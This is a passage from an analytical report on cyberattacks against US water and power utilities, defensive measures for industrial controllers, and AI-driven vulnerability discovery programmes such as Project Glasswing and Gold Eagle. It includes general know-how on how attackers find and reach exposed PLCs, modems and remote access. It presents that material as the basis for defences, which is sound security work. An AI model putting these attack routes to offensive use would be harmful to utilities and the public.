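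McLaughlin reported on August 12 that no Iranian group had claimed the attacks, although one anonymous expert mentioned intelligence tying them to the Revolutionary Guard. CSIS reports that CyberAv3ngers did claim responsibility, but this is weak evidence because, as CSIS notes, such groups use publicity to exaggerate what they have done. *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* (Schneier, 2026) quotes President Trump rejecting the Iranian explanation and blaming Minnesota's "grossly incompetent" officials. Trump did not explain how Minnesota could be to blame for attacks in the other states.

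Specialists also disagree about how serious the attacks were. Rob Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many targets being hit at once with effects on operations. CSIS calls the attacks opportunistic and unsophisticated, and argues that their main purpose was to frighten people. Both could be right, since an unsophisticated attack can still stop pumps in several states.

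The affected states switched quickly to manual control and backup water, which clearly limited the harm in places such as Braham. CSIS praises this response and says it prevented flooding and contamination. That slightly overstates its success, because some utilities had reported flooding to the FBI.

No public evidence shows that the attackers used AI. Neither the notice from the FBI and EPA nor CISA's alert mentions it, and the attackers had little need for it because some controllers still had their factory passwords.

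A case in Mexico is better evidence of AI use in an attack on a water system. An unknown attacker used tools from Anthropic and OpenAI while trying to take over a local water utility, according to a Dragos report summarised in Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*. The attempt was part of a campaign against nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacks of July 2026 are instead evidence of how many water systems are open to anyone who looks for them, with or without AI.

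### A long, quiet intrusion at Littleton

The Volt Typhoon intrusion at Littleton and the July attacks both hit small victims but otherwise had almost nothing in common. The Littleton utility supplies electricity to Littleton and Boxborough, Massachusetts, and water to Littleton. The intruders got in through a year-old flaw in a firewall, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading: Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, which summarizes a trade article.

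The intruders were inside the utility's network from February to November 2023. The FBI alerted the utility just before Thanksgiving, according to CyberInsider. The utility had begun installing monitoring software from Dragos in August, but Dragos's threat-hunting service, in which analysts search a customer's network for intruders, was not yet fully connected. Dragos and the utility then sped up the installation, and the analysts found traces of the intruders using standard file-sharing and remote-desktop functions to move between machines.

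Accounts differ on how far the intruders got. CSIS places them inside the OT network. According to MITRE's summary, segmentation kept them from compromising it. Dragos (2025), which investigated the intrusion, writes only that they were active "close to" the OT. But Dragos also found that the utility's IT and OT traffic had been mixed on one network before the clean-up, so the separation was probably incomplete. The group most likely stole information about the control systems without gaining control of them.

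The Dragos account is partly a marketing document and gives the company's product much of the credit, but it is still useful for understanding the utility's situation. Littleton had a small staff, no OT security specialists and more security advisories than it could handle. It was probably better placed than many utilities of its size, because it had been preparing to improve its monitoring before it knew of the breach, with help from a government-funded grant programme.

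Dragos later determined that the intrusion was part of a wider Chinese effort to gain positions inside US infrastructure, according to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025). An intruder who only gathers information gives staff little reason to investigate, because the pumps and screens keep working. With AI agents to do the searching and note-taking, such a group could probably maintain access to many more small utilities at once.

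### Large and small operators

An organization's size affects its exposure as much within a sector as between sectors. A large bank or grid operator can employ a security team that works around the clock, but two people run the water and wastewater systems in Cavendish, Vermont. One of them, Chris Hughes, told NPR that he was "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water. He and his colleague also have to deal with storms, breakdowns and wires chewed by squirrels.

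The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. WaterISAC, through which water utilities share threat warnings, has about 400 members. Even if every member were a separate utility, fewer than three in every thousand would belong. Membership is an imperfect measure of security, and utilities can get public warnings without joining. But warnings are of limited use to a utility if nobody there has time to read them or knows which modems the contractor installed.

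Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, counts rural water utilities among the most vulnerable infrastructure operators in the country. The Water Watch Center, launched in August to connect small utilities with security help, had heard from more than 100 systems by late November, according to Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*. That is a reasonable start, but it is less than 0.1% of the country's water systems.

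State governments cannot easily fill the gap. State technology and emergency offices contacted by NPR after the July attacks commonly said they had little view into local systems. Local utilities lacked the money and expertise to look for intruders themselves. Several officials also faced the loss of federal help after the cuts to CISA. California escaped the July attacks, but a spokesperson for its emergency office said federal cuts had weakened threat intelligence and technical support.

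Large water utilities are also exposed. The most damaging of the July attacks hit a utility that serves 300,000 people, and CISA reported that the attackers were targeting water organisations of all sizes. Large utilities have more pump stations and contractors, so there are more places where someone may have left a modem open. A successful attack on a large utility also cuts off water to far more people.

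Small operators also have the advantage that they can often run their plants by hand. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had kept remote technology out of his system because securing it would cost too much. This is realistic for a town with a few pumps, but much less so for a regional utility with hundreds of sites, or for a small one whose only operator lives an hour away and needs remote access at night.

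Large and small utilities therefore need different kinds of help. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer et al., 2026) calls for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help at smaller ones. Telling a two-person utility to build a monitoring centre would achieve little, but a one-day visit to take its controllers off the internet could remove most of the risk that the July attackers exploited.

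Other sectors have the same divide. CSIS reports that small and medium-sized businesses usually lack dedicated security staff, and that nearly one in five of those that suffered an attack closed or declared bankruptcy. A small hospital or parts maker may therefore resemble a rural water plant more than the largest company in its own sector, and the table's sector ratings describe it poorly.

### What the numbers miss

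Attack counts probably understate the number of vulnerable systems. The "over 100" systems in July 2026 and the 75 devices in the 2023 campaign include only equipment that attackers targeted or compromised. At least as many controllers are open to the internet, and probably many more, since attackers are unlikely to have tried every one. The grid regulator's figure of 60 new susceptible points a day is hard to interpret because a "point" could be anything from a harmless sensor to a control-room server.

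Many incident counts also depend on victims noticing an attack and choosing to report it. The July attacks were relatively easy to count once officials began asking, because a stopped pump is hard to miss. Littleton, by contrast, needed an alert from the FBI to notice its attack. Lee told NPR that there were also July victims outside the water sector, but the public counts cover only water. Water's apparent lead over other sectors may therefore come partly from the attention it received.

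Security companies produce many of the other figures. One of them, Check Point, counted 1,162 cyberattacks on US utilities in 2024, 75 percent more than the year before, according to CSIS. A company can count only the attacks it detects in the networks and data it has access to, and its total may rise because it gains customers or changes what it calls an attack. An increase is plausible, but the percentage is much less reliable, and comparing it with another company's figure for hospitals or banks would be unwise.

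CSIS attributes a record $16.6 billion in losses to ransomware in 2024, but the amount appears to be the FBI's total for all reported internet crime that year, including ordinary fraud. The figure is therefore a poor measure of the cost of attacks on hospitals or other infrastructure.

Sectors are hardest to compare when one faces common attacks that do little damage and another faces rare ones that could do a great deal. CSIS graded the Georgia attack as medium and all the others in its count as medium-low or low. Water would look far more dangerous than electricity if sectors were ranked only by the number of attacks, but the bulk grid would probably come first in a ranking by worst plausible outcome. That second ranking would rest on very few cases, because attackers have seldom caused blackouts.

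Neither ranking accounts well for intrusions that cause no immediate disruption. The Littleton breach would count as one incident with no reported outage, and would rank below a town that lost its pump for two hours. Yet the stolen information could help an attacker cause a much larger outage later, and the victim could not tell from its own records when that would happen.

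## Cutting off and locking down control systems

An exploit is useless to an attacker who cannot send it to the device. Operators can therefore protect a PLC without knowing its flaws, by removing routes to it and limiting what an intruder who reaches it can change.

Most of the official advice on isolating and securing control systems comes from two documents. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's NCSC issued in January 2026 with seven partners in six other countries, describes how a plant should connect to outside networks. Its eight principles are goals, not minimum requirements. The August advisory on Siemens controllers from the NSA and its partners is more like a task list for a plant engineer. A small utility may manage only a few of the tasks at first. EPA's *U.S. Water Systems Should Strengthen Cybersecurity in Light of Middle East Activity*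 (2026) gives water systems three immediate steps: limit the PLCs' exposure to the internet, keep them in run mode so that nobody can modify them remotely, and replace default passwords.

### Knowing what is connected

The NSA asks owners to start with an inventory, in which they list every Siemens S7 controller, check its firmware against a trusted copy, look for any route to it from an outside network, and identify every workstation that can program it. The inventory helps owners find modems and other outside connections to disconnect, though it doesn't block any step of an intrusion by itself.

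Cole Dutton, an analyst in EPA's water office, said that utilities often did not know their devices were open to the internet until the agency contacted them, MeriTalk reported. The security company Forescout searched public records for the cities that attackers hit in July 2026 and found remote-access services with names suggesting water utilities. Their owners had apparently abandoned these services months or years earlier.

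Drawing up the list takes mainly staff time and visits to remote sites, and it can still be incomplete. A radio link inside the plant may not appear on any network diagram, but NCSC treats it as part of the network's outer edge because someone outside the site may be able to pick up the signal. CISA will scan an operator's internet addresses for free, but a cellular modem normally takes its address from the phone company's range, so a scan of the utility's own addresses will miss it. Old phone bills may be a better way to find the modem, unless the contractor who installed it also pays for its service.

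### Taking controllers off the internet

Removing a PLC from the public internet stops an attacker from finding it through a search service and closes the most direct way in. NCSC's basic rule is that every connection should start inside the plant. The control system can send readings out, but the firewall refuses any connection attempted from outside. An attacker with an unknown exploit for the PLC then has no direct way to deliver it.

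Remote pump stations are harder to protect because a cellular modem may be their only practical link. In the simplest installation, the phone company gives the modem a public address, and anyone on the internet can reach the PLC behind it. The FBI and EPA suggest several private alternatives that still give the utility its readings. A private access point name (APN) keeps the modem's traffic in a closed part of the phone company's network, while a virtual private network (VPN) encrypts traffic between the pump station and the control room.

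Unplugging a modem that nobody needs costs little more than the trip to the site. Replacing one that staff rely on usually requires paying a monthly fee for a private service and changing the settings at every station. The operator on call also loses the convenience of logging in from any computer.

Contractors may resist the change or undo it. Some need an internet connection to monitor and maintain their customers' equipment and may not know about the attacks, so the FBI, CISA and partner agencies tell operators to speak to them directly. A technician who finds the old connection gone can easily install another modem to finish a repair. The modems also need strong passwords and updates. In one reported case, the Iranian-affiliated attackers put their own remote-access software on a victim's modems.

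### Separating the office from the plant

Segmentation limits which other machines an intruder can reach after taking control of one. On a flat network, every device can reach every other. NCSC gives the example of a contractor who connects by VPN to service one piece of equipment and can then reach everything else. Anyone who steals the contractor's login gets the same access.

At minimum, NCSC recommends controlling traffic between parts of a plant with fixed rules, on routers and switches, about which machines may communicate. A more advanced firewall can also inspect commands. For example, it could let the office read a tank level but block any command that would change the pump. The firewall can inspect encrypted commands only if it can decrypt them, and an intruder who takes over the firewall can then read the decrypted traffic too.

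The NCSC and the NSA both recommend placing a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a small separate network, between the office and plant networks. If managers want daily figures for water production, for example, the plant copies its readings to a database in the DMZ and the managers' computers query the copy, so no office computer needs to contact the control system.

Separating an existing flat network can be slow and expensive. Staff have to work out which connections the plant depends on, and a wrong rule can cut the control room off from a pump. Later exceptions, each added for a good reason, can gradually reopen the routes that separation closed. AI agents can exploit even small mistakes, as the router error in AISI's Zero Energy test showed.

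Firewalls have flaws too, and the Littleton intruders got in through one. Segmentation therefore moves much of the risk from PLCs, which are hard to patch, to a device the operator can patch without stopping the plant. This is an improvement only if someone maintains the firewall. NCSC says that boundary devices should never be obsolete and that operators should replace them before the vendor's support ends.

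### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is hardware that physically allows data to flow in only one direction. If the plant's only link to the office network is a diode that sends data out of the plant, an intruder in the office network cannot send a command to a PLC, whatever exploits they have. A configuration mistake cannot reverse the flow either.

A data diode also blocks legitimate users from sending anything back. Vendors cannot repair equipment through it, nor can staff change a set point from home. The operator needs special hardware, and often extra software, because most programs are designed to receive a reply when they send data. For a small water utility, a well-maintained firewall is probably a better use of the money. Diodes make more sense at a power station or chemical works, where an outage could be much worse and staff are always on site.

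Diodes can stop protecting a plant when operators try to regain the convenience they lost by installing them. NCSC warns against installing one in each direction and letting software on the plant side process whatever arrives, since this reopens a route for an attack. A diode doesn't check what passes through it, so one that points into the plant can carry malicious data. In an emergency, an operator with a diode that points outwards can cut every other connection and still send readings to people outside.

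### Letting staff and contractors in

Few plants can do without remote access. NCSC recommends that outsiders connect to a jump host, an intermediate computer in the DMZ that then connects to the equipment. The jump host should require multi-factor authentication (MFA), meaning a password plus a second proof of identity such as a security key. Many PLCs do not support MFA, but the FBI, CISA and partner agencies note that a VPN or gateway in front of the PLC can add it.

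MFA blocks an intruder who has stolen or guessed a password, but not one who takes over a contractor's laptop after the contractor has logged in. Forescout describes gateways that reduce this risk by showing the user only a picture of the control screen, so the user's computer never communicates directly with the equipment. The intruder could still use any on-screen control that the contractor is allowed to use.

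Another precaution is just-in-time access, which keeps the connection off until someone needs it. This gives an intruder fewer hours to work in, but a contractor called at two in the morning has to wait for an employee to open the link, which is a burden for a utility with two employees. The NCSC allows emergency accounts that bypass the usual controls, provided that any attempt to use one sets off the most serious alarm. If staff use the emergency account for routine work, it becomes the kind of permanent login that just-in-time access was meant to replace.

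Contractors' access is often insecure for organisational reasons. Several technicians may share one account, or the account may stay open after the contract ends. NCSC advises operators to write security requirements into the contract and to make sure they can be tightened later. A small town may have little bargaining power to get these terms, especially if only one company nearby services its equipment.

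### Locking the controller and the workstation

Changing a factory password blocks the easiest way into a device and costs almost nothing, but staff need a safe place to keep the new password where they can find it at night. If owners leave the password feature off, attackers can turn it on and lock them out. The FBI and EPA say the July attackers did this to some owners.

Passwords are probably the weakest of these measures against an unknown exploit, because some flaws let an attacker bypass the login. Older controllers also may not support strong passwords. Forescout lists a low limit on password length among the known flaws of the MicroLogix PLCs.

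Write protection applies at the last step of an attack, when the intruder tries to change what the equipment does. Many PLCs have a physical switch, which a remote attacker cannot turn. With the switch in the run position, the PLC carries out its program but blocks remote changes to its logic, configuration or firmware. The NSA also recommends software settings that restrict changes to Siemens controllers, but an intruder who controls the engineering workstation may be able to turn those off.

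Someone has to visit each site to turn the switch before and after every program update, so staff and contractors may leave it in the remote position for years. The FBI, CISA and partner agencies warn operators to check the program before they move the switch to run, because run mode locks in whatever program is there, including an attacker's version. Even in run mode, an intruder at the control-room screen can probably still change a set point, because staff need to do so while the pump is running. A serious flaw in the controller's firmware could also let an attacker bypass the switch.

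The last measure is to let each engineering workstation run only the programs on an approved list. This should stop AI-written scripts like those in the Siemens campaign from running on those workstations, but it creates extra work whenever the vendor updates its software or a technician needs a new tool.

A workstation's list of approved programs has no effect on programs that run on other machines. The Iranian-affiliated attackers connected to exposed PLCs with the manufacturers' own programming software, which they ran on rented servers. To stop this, the operator has to close the route to the PLC or set the PLC to accept commands only from known machines. The list also does little against an intruder who takes over the workstation, because the approved software is already on it.

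### The same intrusion in two networks

A hypothetical utility serves 3,000 people from a treatment plant and a well two miles away. A contractor built its network years ago. The well's PLC has a cellular modem with a public address, a factory password and its mode switch set to remote. Office computers share a flat network with the control room, which can also reach the well. The contractor has a permanent VPN login.

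The utility then moves the modem to a private cellular service and puts a firewall and DMZ between the office and plant networks. The contractor now needs MFA to log in to a jump host, which staff switch on only when necessary. The PLC has a new password and accepts commands only from two known machines, and its mode switch stays in the run position.

The attacker has an exploit for the PLC that nobody else knows about.

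| Attacker's step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Find the PLC | A search service lists its address | The modem has no public address, so the search finds nothing |
| Send the exploit over the internet | The exploit reaches the PLC and works | The attacker has no route to the PLC |
| Trick an office employee with an email | The infected computer can reach the PLC | The infected computer can reach only a copy of the plant's readings |
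| Use the contractor's stolen password | It opens the whole network at any hour | The jump host is usually off, and the password alone is not enough |
| Change the pump's program | The PLC accepts the change | The run position blocks ordinary changes, though the exploit might get round it |

The improved network still has weak points. An attacker could find a flaw in the firewall, or take over the contractor's session during the hour when the jump host is on. The most likely failure is a second modem that the contractor once fitted at the well and everybody forgot about. An attacker could use it to find the PLC and send the exploit as before, because traffic through that modem bypasses the new firewall.

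If money is short, the utility should first move the known modem to a private service. That alone would stop an attack like those of July 2026, while a new office firewall would not. The utility should next check for other modems, then deal with the password and switch, which a technician can do on the same visit. It can then save up for the firewall and jump host.

### What happened after owners were warned

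Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* provides the clearest evidence that warnings can reduce exposure. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found nearly 400 browser-based control screens for US water facilities in October 2024. Only 95 required a login, while 264 let anyone watch and 40 let anyone take control. EPA and CISA (2024) issued a fact sheet about such screens that December.

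Censys sent its list to EPA and to the vendor of the software. The vendor was noncommittal at first but began helping its customers after EPA contacted it as well. Owners had secured 24 percent of the open systems within nine days and 58 percent by mid-November. By May 2025, fewer than 20 of the original 304 were still open. Censys searched for the software's security certificate rather than the original internet addresses, so systems that had only changed address did not count as fixed.

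Censys had no comparison group, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a rapid fall. The circumstances were unusually favourable, though, because all the systems used one vendor's product and the web pages generally named the owner and location. EPA has also handled smaller cases this way. In June 2025 it found four exposed systems in Colorado, and state staff immediately contacted the utilities, according to Aqua Talk's *Coordination with Public Water Systems on SCADA Vulnerabilities* (2025). EPA says it directly eliminated 350 vulnerabilities at water systems in 2025, a small number for a country with about 152,000 such systems.

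Most exposed equipment is harder to trace to an owner. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) estimates that 70 percent of exposed industrial systems are on consumer or mobile networks, where public records often identify only the phone company. The phone company has no authority over the PLC, but it knows who pays for the connection and could perhaps forward the warning.

Even so, counts of Rockwell controllers have fallen. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* gives a total for April 2026, when US agencies first warned about the Iranian-affiliated campaign, and its *CISA Alert* (2026) gives a total for July 30. Forescout used a different scanning service, Shodan.

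| What the scan counted | Earlier | Later | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell controllers, worldwide | 7,814 (March 2020) | 4,169 (June 2026) | −47% | Forescout |
| Rockwell controllers, worldwide | 5,219 (April 2026) | 4,148 (July 2026) | −21% | Censys |
| Rockwell controllers, US only | 3,891 (April 2026) | 2,945 (July 2026) | −24% | Censys |
| All industrial systems, worldwide | About 129,000 (2024) | About 134,000 (early 2026) | +4% | Censys |

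Between April and July, the number of exposed Rockwell controllers fell by 24 percent in the United States but by only 9 percent elsewhere. The US warnings may have had some effect, but the evidence is not strong. The July attackers changed some controllers' addresses, which may have removed a few from the count. Results also differ between scanning services, as Cheek (2026) discusses in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*. Forescout's count had risen again to 4,407 by August 3, a week after the attacks.

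The total number of industrial systems exposed online has barely changed. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, also finds flat counts and doubts that years of repeated warnings have had much effect. Owners seem to be disconnecting some well-publicised products while other equipment takes their place online.

American warnings may also fail to reach most of the owners concerned. The day after the Siemens advisory, the security company Modat found 7,435 Siemens S7 services still reachable from the internet. Only 362 of them were in the United States, while Japan and Turkey each had more than 1,000. One day was too short for owners to react, so the total does not show whether the advisory worked. Europe's share of all exposed industrial systems fell from 36.5 percent in 2024 to 32 percent in early 2026, mostly because of France, Italy and Belgium. Censys mentions new EU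 security rules as a possible reason.

Exposing fewer controllers to the internet should reduce incidents, and reviews of recent attacks support this. Forescout found that attackers could have caused all the publicly described effects of the July attacks without exploiting a software flaw. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, studied 18 months of activity by CyberAv3ngers. The attackers got in through controllers that anyone could reach from the internet and never needed a previously unknown flaw, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). Disconnecting those controllers from the internet would have blocked that route.

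There is less evidence for segmentation and one-way gateways, because these attackers never had to cross from an office network to a plant. Littleton is a closer test, but accounts disagree about whether segmentation kept the intruders out of the control system. Nobody appears to have compared similar utilities with and without these measures, so the case for them rests mainly on how they work. That case is stronger for a one-way gateway than for a firewall, because someone has to keep a firewall's settings correct for years.

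## Finding and repairing flaws at the source

Isolating a PLC leaves its flaws in place, and only the people who maintain its software can remove them. AI models now help these maintainers find flaws much faster than they can repair them.

Much of this code is open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse it. Vendors build open-source components into firewalls, gateways and industrial equipment, so a single flaw can end up in many products. Many of the maintainers, the people who look after these components, are volunteers.

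### How a model searches for flaws

A model reads the code and looks for places where the program fails to check something it should, such as the length of an incoming message. The model can then write a test to see whether the program misbehaves. The tools described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) map the code for likely targets, divide the search among several agents, sort the results and draft reports. Any apparent flaw is still unconfirmed at this stage.

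Models have become much better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example, in which a Claude model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, later helped Mozilla find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox.

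Vendors have an advantage over attackers because they can search their code for flaws before releasing it, when a repair requires nothing from customers. The advantage is smaller for open-source code, since attackers can read it too.

At a water plant, the method cannot help much with a controller whose vendor no longer issues patches. It also does not add the sender check that the original Modbus protocol lacks, and it would not have stopped the attacks of July 2026, which did not require a software flaw.

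### An earlier test of automated repair

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether software could also do the repairs. It ended in August 2025. Seven teams reached the final, where their systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs, without human help.

Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

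The systems repaired about 80 percent of the planted flaws they found, but the competition left out most of the human work. A maintainer has to read a proposed patch, make sure it doesn't break something for existing users, and remain responsible for it for years afterwards, which may be harder than writing it.

### One flaw from discovery to release

In March 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Claude to find a critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, and make a fake bank site look genuine. Anthropic's public record of the finding, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, gives the dates.

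Anthropic logged the flaw on March 26. A person then validates each flaw by reproducing it and judging how serious it is. Anthropic usually pays one of six outside security firms to do this, but its own staff validated this one. They reported it privately to the maintainers, who acknowledged it the same day.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor or maintainer and withholds the details until a patch is out or a deadline passes, usually 90 days. The wolfSSL maintainers took only 13 days to release a patched version, 5.9.1, on April 8. In the accompanying note, reproduced by Openwall (2026), they thanked Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic for the report. Anthropic published its own account on June 2.

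Outside review can add some time. Another wolfSSL flaw, recorded in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, went through a firm called Calif and reached the maintainers a week after Anthropic logged it. The record dates the patch to May 7 but places the fix in version 5.9.1, which came out a month earlier, so Anthropic's counts of repairs can evidently lag behind the repairs.

After version 5.9.1 is published, a vendor that uses wolfSSL in a gateway still has to add it to its own firmware, test the firmware and release it before an operator can install the repair. wolfSSL is backed by a company with paid staff, which many open-source projects lack.

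### Project Glasswing and its counterparts

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026 to give selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. It offered the model to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it merged the project with another access scheme and divided users into three tiers (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

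After a month, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Anthropic's update did not include a comparable total for repairs, and partners often fix their own products without announcing it.

OpenAI and Google have similar tools. TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code* reports that OpenAI launched Aardvark in late 2025 and that Amazon and Microsoft use agents internally to find and repair flaws. Aardvark was first available to invited testers, and OpenAI credited it at launch with finding ten flaws that received CVE identifiers. Google said in August 2025 that its Big Sleep agent had reported its first 20 flaws, and in October that another agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 fixes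 to open-source projects. These counts predate the strongest current models, so they are a poor guide to how the companies compare now.

The best public figures cover the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself. They are on a dashboard that was last updated on November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves some of the counts for May 22.

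| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (rated high or critical only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (rated high or critical only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for that. The reported flaws are therefore not simply a subset of the confirmed ones. The published flaws include one in open62541, which implements a protocol that industrial machines use to exchange data. Others are in DHIS2, a system for managing health data, and FreeRDP, a tool for controlling a computer remotely.

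### Disagreement about the counts

Reviewers confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they checked in the November figures, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

The severity ratings are also in doubt. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severely. Anthropic's outside reviewers agreed with Claude far more often than the maintainers did. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings are probably the better guide to actual risk, although they have a reason to play down flaws in their own code.

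Garrity works for the security company VulnCheck and has followed the project since its launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 repaired flaws, not 629. The lower figure comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which reveals a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the criticism, accepts some of it but finds that other parts misread Anthropic's numbers. KIberblick also notes that the ledger omits repairs by partners such as Microsoft and Cisco.

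At least one of VulnCheck's arguments seems to rest on a misreading. In the ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own, but VulnCheck took the more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The worry is still reasonable, since Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

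VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited just two of the 442 flaws with CVE entries that it credits to Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that the flaws don't matter, because nobody will exploit a flaw if the programme works as intended and maintainers repair it before any attacker learns of it.

### Why repair is the bottleneck

Suppose maintainers receive 30 confirmed flaws a month and repair 20. The backlog grows by 10 a month and reaches 120 after a year, when a flaw added to the end of the queue waits six months for repair. If a better AI model doubles the number of confirmed flaws to 60 a month and maintainers still repair 20, the backlog grows by 40 a month.

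The order of repairs also matters. If only 15 of the 30 flaws are serious, the maintainers can fix those promptly and let the minor ones pile up. A large backlog is therefore less alarming when maintainers can quickly tell which flaws are serious, but unreliable severity ratings make that harder.

The real figures are much more lopsided than the example. Between May 22 and November 2, about 650 flaws were reported each month and about 100 were patched. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. If Anthropic had stopped reporting in November and repairs had continued at the same pace, patching the remaining flaws would have taken almost four years.

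That calculation is rough because some of the unchecked reports are false alarms, maintainers will decline to fix some real flaws, and Anthropic misses some patches that come without a public notice. In May, Anthropic also argued that most reports were still within the 90-day period and that many more patches would follow. More did follow, but even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by May 22, about 970 of those flaws would still have had no recorded patch in November, apart from any that Anthropic has since dropped from the count.

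Another backlog forms before flaws are reported to maintainers. The models added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws between early September and early November, and by then people had reviewed about one in six of all candidates. Anthropic says that it and its reviewers have confirmed many flaws they have not yet had the capacity to report.

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were already severely short of time, partly because other people were sending them so many poor AI-written reports, and some asked the company to slow down. Nearly 1,500 of the flaws reported by November had received no reply. Anthropic puts the average repair time for a serious flaw at two weeks, but this presumably covers only repaired flaws.

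Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source maintainers fix theirs. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in the whole period the dashboard covers. Those companies have paid engineers who know the code and can approve changes. This suggests that the shortage is mostly of people with the time and authority to accept repairs, rather than people or models able to write them.

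Money can buy some of that time. TNW (2026) reported that in August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, including repairs. The credits only pay for using a model, so volunteers cannot use them to take time off from their day jobs. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort through reports.

A newer service tries to shorten the queue by sending out reports before any person has reviewed them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service, which is free for open-source projects that sign up. The company recommends it only for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Early results are available for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had to read 19 of the 34 published reports only to decide that they were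 not vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had nine still to assess. Curl is well tested, so its results may not be typical.

By October Anthropic (2026) itself conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

Several AI companies searching the same software will often find the same flaws and burden its maintainers with duplicate reports. A clearinghouse can collect the reports, merge the duplicates and decide which flaws to fix first. President Trump called for one in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, according to *White House Launches 'Gold Eagle' AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026).

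According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the clearinghouse consists of the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director, the secretaries of defense and homeland security, and the heads of the NSA and CISA. Their tasks are to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, to find and validate vulnerabilities, and to set priorities for repairing them and distributing the patches.

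The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the clearinghouse is housed in the Treasury Department. This is unusual because CISA already coordinates security across sectors, and it may reflect an early focus on banks. According to CPO Magazine, reports go through VINCE, a platform on which the government is working with Carnegie Mellon University.

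The order makes participation voluntary, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) explains. An AI company can decline to share what its models find, and a vendor can ignore the priorities.

Two weeks after the launch, the administration had not explained how companies could take part, how it would protect confidential information, or how it would rank flaws, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It also had not named the open-source groups and infrastructure companies involved, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*. Confidentiality is especially important because a database of serious, unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and a vendor might reasonably hesitate to add to it.

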